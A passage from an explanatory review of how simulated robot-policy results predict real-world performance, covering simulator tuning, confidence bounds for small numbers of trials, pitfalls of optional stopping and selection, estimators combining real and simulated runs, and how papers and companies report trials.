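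The researchers tested the simulator with sliding on and off and with 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements. Turning off both gave the best match with the real robot and raised the correlation for success from 0.18 to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of policy pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from nine to five.

These improvements are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and real runs. The correlation of 0.844 is also imprecise because it is based on only nine policies. Its approximate 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.97, even without allowing for the choice of settings.

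The change made the simulator better at predicting results on the real robot, but it didn't clearly produce better policies. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that exploit sliding fail disastrously on a real robot. Yet on the measure that includes route length, the three policies trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64 on the real robot, while the six trained without it scored 0.33 to 0.74. Those six were also trained with movement noise, so the comparison can't separate the effect of sliding from the effect of noise.

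Later navigation research, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), also turned sliding off so that policies could not exploit it. Based on tests that included real legged robots, *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2023) argued that less detailed simulation can improve transfer in navigation. One possible reason is that a policy can't exploit physics that the simulator leaves out. *EmbodiedSplat* (2025) again examined how well simulated results predict real ones, using rooms reconstructed from iPhone recordings.

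For robot arms, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between results on its simulated benchmark and in 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. The real results came from separate projects, so the policies had probably never trained in this simulator. As with *X2Real*, the correlation may not hold for policies trained in the simulator with reinforcement learning.

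### What twenty clean runs prove

Suppose a policy completes 20 runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^{20}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with $n$ clean runs is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Twenty runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in eight, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is still 14%. Getting that limit below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299. One failure in 20 runs raises the limit to about 22%.

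When a policy succeeds in only some of its runs, the Wilson interval gives a range for its true success rate. *DynamicManip* (2026), which trains robot arms to handle moving objects, uses this interval. For $x$ successes in $n$ runs, it is

$$\frac{x + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{x\,(n-x)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The mug-grasping policy that succeeded in 8 of 10 real attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even with 100 simulated trials per setting, some of the intervals in *DynamicManip* are almost 20 percentage points wide.

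These calculations assume that the runs are independent and that the team fixed their number in advance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) explains that checking the results repeatedly and deciding when to stop invalidates the stated confidence. Suppose a policy fails in 14% of runs, and after each failure the team tightens a screw and restarts the count from zero. The chance of 20 consecutive runs without a failure is about 5% on the first attempt, but the chance of at least one such streak in five attempts is about 23%.

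Choosing among policies causes the same problem. Suppose a team tests 20 policies 20 times each, and every policy has a true failure rate of 15%. There is a 55% chance that at least one will have a perfect record. If the team selects that policy and uses the formula, it will wrongly claim a failure rate below 14%. The 20 runs were a reasonable way to choose the policy, but the team needs new runs to estimate how often it fails.

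Independent runs also have to cover the conditions in which the robot will work. Twenty runs on one dry floor with a full battery support a claim only about those conditions. To support a broader claim, the team can list the floors, loads and battery levels the robot will encounter and choose from that list at random for each run.

### Combining real and simulated runs

SureSim reduces the number of real runs needed by adding simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, match each real run with a simulated run of the same situation, such as the same object in the same place. They then simulate many more situations without running them on the robot. The estimate of the policy's real performance is

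$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{paired}} (Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f_i$ is the simulated score in situation $i$, $Y_i$ is the real one, $n$ is the number of pairs and $N$ is the number of extra simulations. The first term is the simulator's average, and the second corrects its bias. If the policy succeeds in 90% of all simulations, but in the matched runs it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 70% on the robot, the estimate is $90 - 18 = 72\%$.

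An exploit that inflates the simulated scores therefore doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make the simulations useless. If a policy succeeds in every simulated run by exploiting the simulator, the simulated scores don't show which situations are hard. The correction then varies as much as the real scores do, and the team needs as many real runs as it would without the simulations.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm that had to pick up and place objects. For one policy, simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 matched pairs of real and simulated runs and 700 extra simulations, the width of the 90% confidence interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width with real runs alone would have taken at least 80 runs, so SureSim reduced the number of real runs needed by more than 25%.

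For a second policy, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was just over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the extra simulations gave no benefit. The method's guarantee assumes the matched and extra situations come from the same distribution. In these experiments, the extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the real ones, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

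*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses a similar estimator to evaluate delicate manipulation. *X4Val* (2026) does not need matched runs because it trains a neural network to predict real results from other data, but according to Chen and Weng, its guarantee holds only for large samples.

Chen and Weng's own method needs no matched runs and lets the team stop at any time. For every possible success rate $\mu$, it starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against $\mu$ before each real run:

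$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda_t\,(y_t - \mu)\big]$$

The result $y_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda_t$ is the stake. If $\mu$ is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 therefore rules out $\mu$ at 95% confidence. For example, with $\mu = 0.8$ and a constant stake of 1, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each failure by 0.2, so 17 successes in a row rule out a success rate of 80%. A test with a fixed number of runs would need only 14 successes in a row, so being able to stop at any time takes three more runs here.

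A set of simulators determines the stakes, and those that better predicted earlier real results have more influence. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid because only real runs change the wealth. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of existing methods, and 32% narrower with 30 or fewer real runs.

### How papers and companies report trials

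Badithela and colleagues write that most studies report success rates from a small number of real trials, such as 20 to 40. Among the robot-arm studies discussed earlier, *IndustReal* reported 120 insertions, and Noseworthy and colleagues ran each policy 45 times per task. Humanoid studies often report less. Lei and colleagues state that all their policies transferred to a real G1, and Morgenstein and colleagues state that their policies ran on Apollo, but neither team gives a success rate.

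Company announcements can be even harder to assess. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that its walking policy transfers to the real robot without further tuning, and includes a video of 10 humanoids using the same network. The video is some evidence that the policy tolerates differences between robots, which a trial on one robot can't provide. But Figure doesn't report the number of trials, the failure rate or the test conditions, and the video can't show how often the policy fails because a company can choose which video to publish.

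Walking doesn't divide naturally into separate trials as insertion does, so hours walked and number of falls would be more informative than a count of successful demonstrations. If a robot walks for a time $T$ without falling, and its risk of falling is constant, the 95% upper confidence bound on its fall rate is about $3/T$. The ANYmal policy that walked for five minutes without failing could therefore fall every 100 seconds on average. Ruling out an average of more than one fall per hour at the same confidence level would take three hours of walking without a fall.

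Some robot-arm researchers also guard against biased judging. RoboArena, a network for testing policies on real robots, has people compare two policies without knowing which is which and combines their preferences into a ranking, according to Wan and colleagues.
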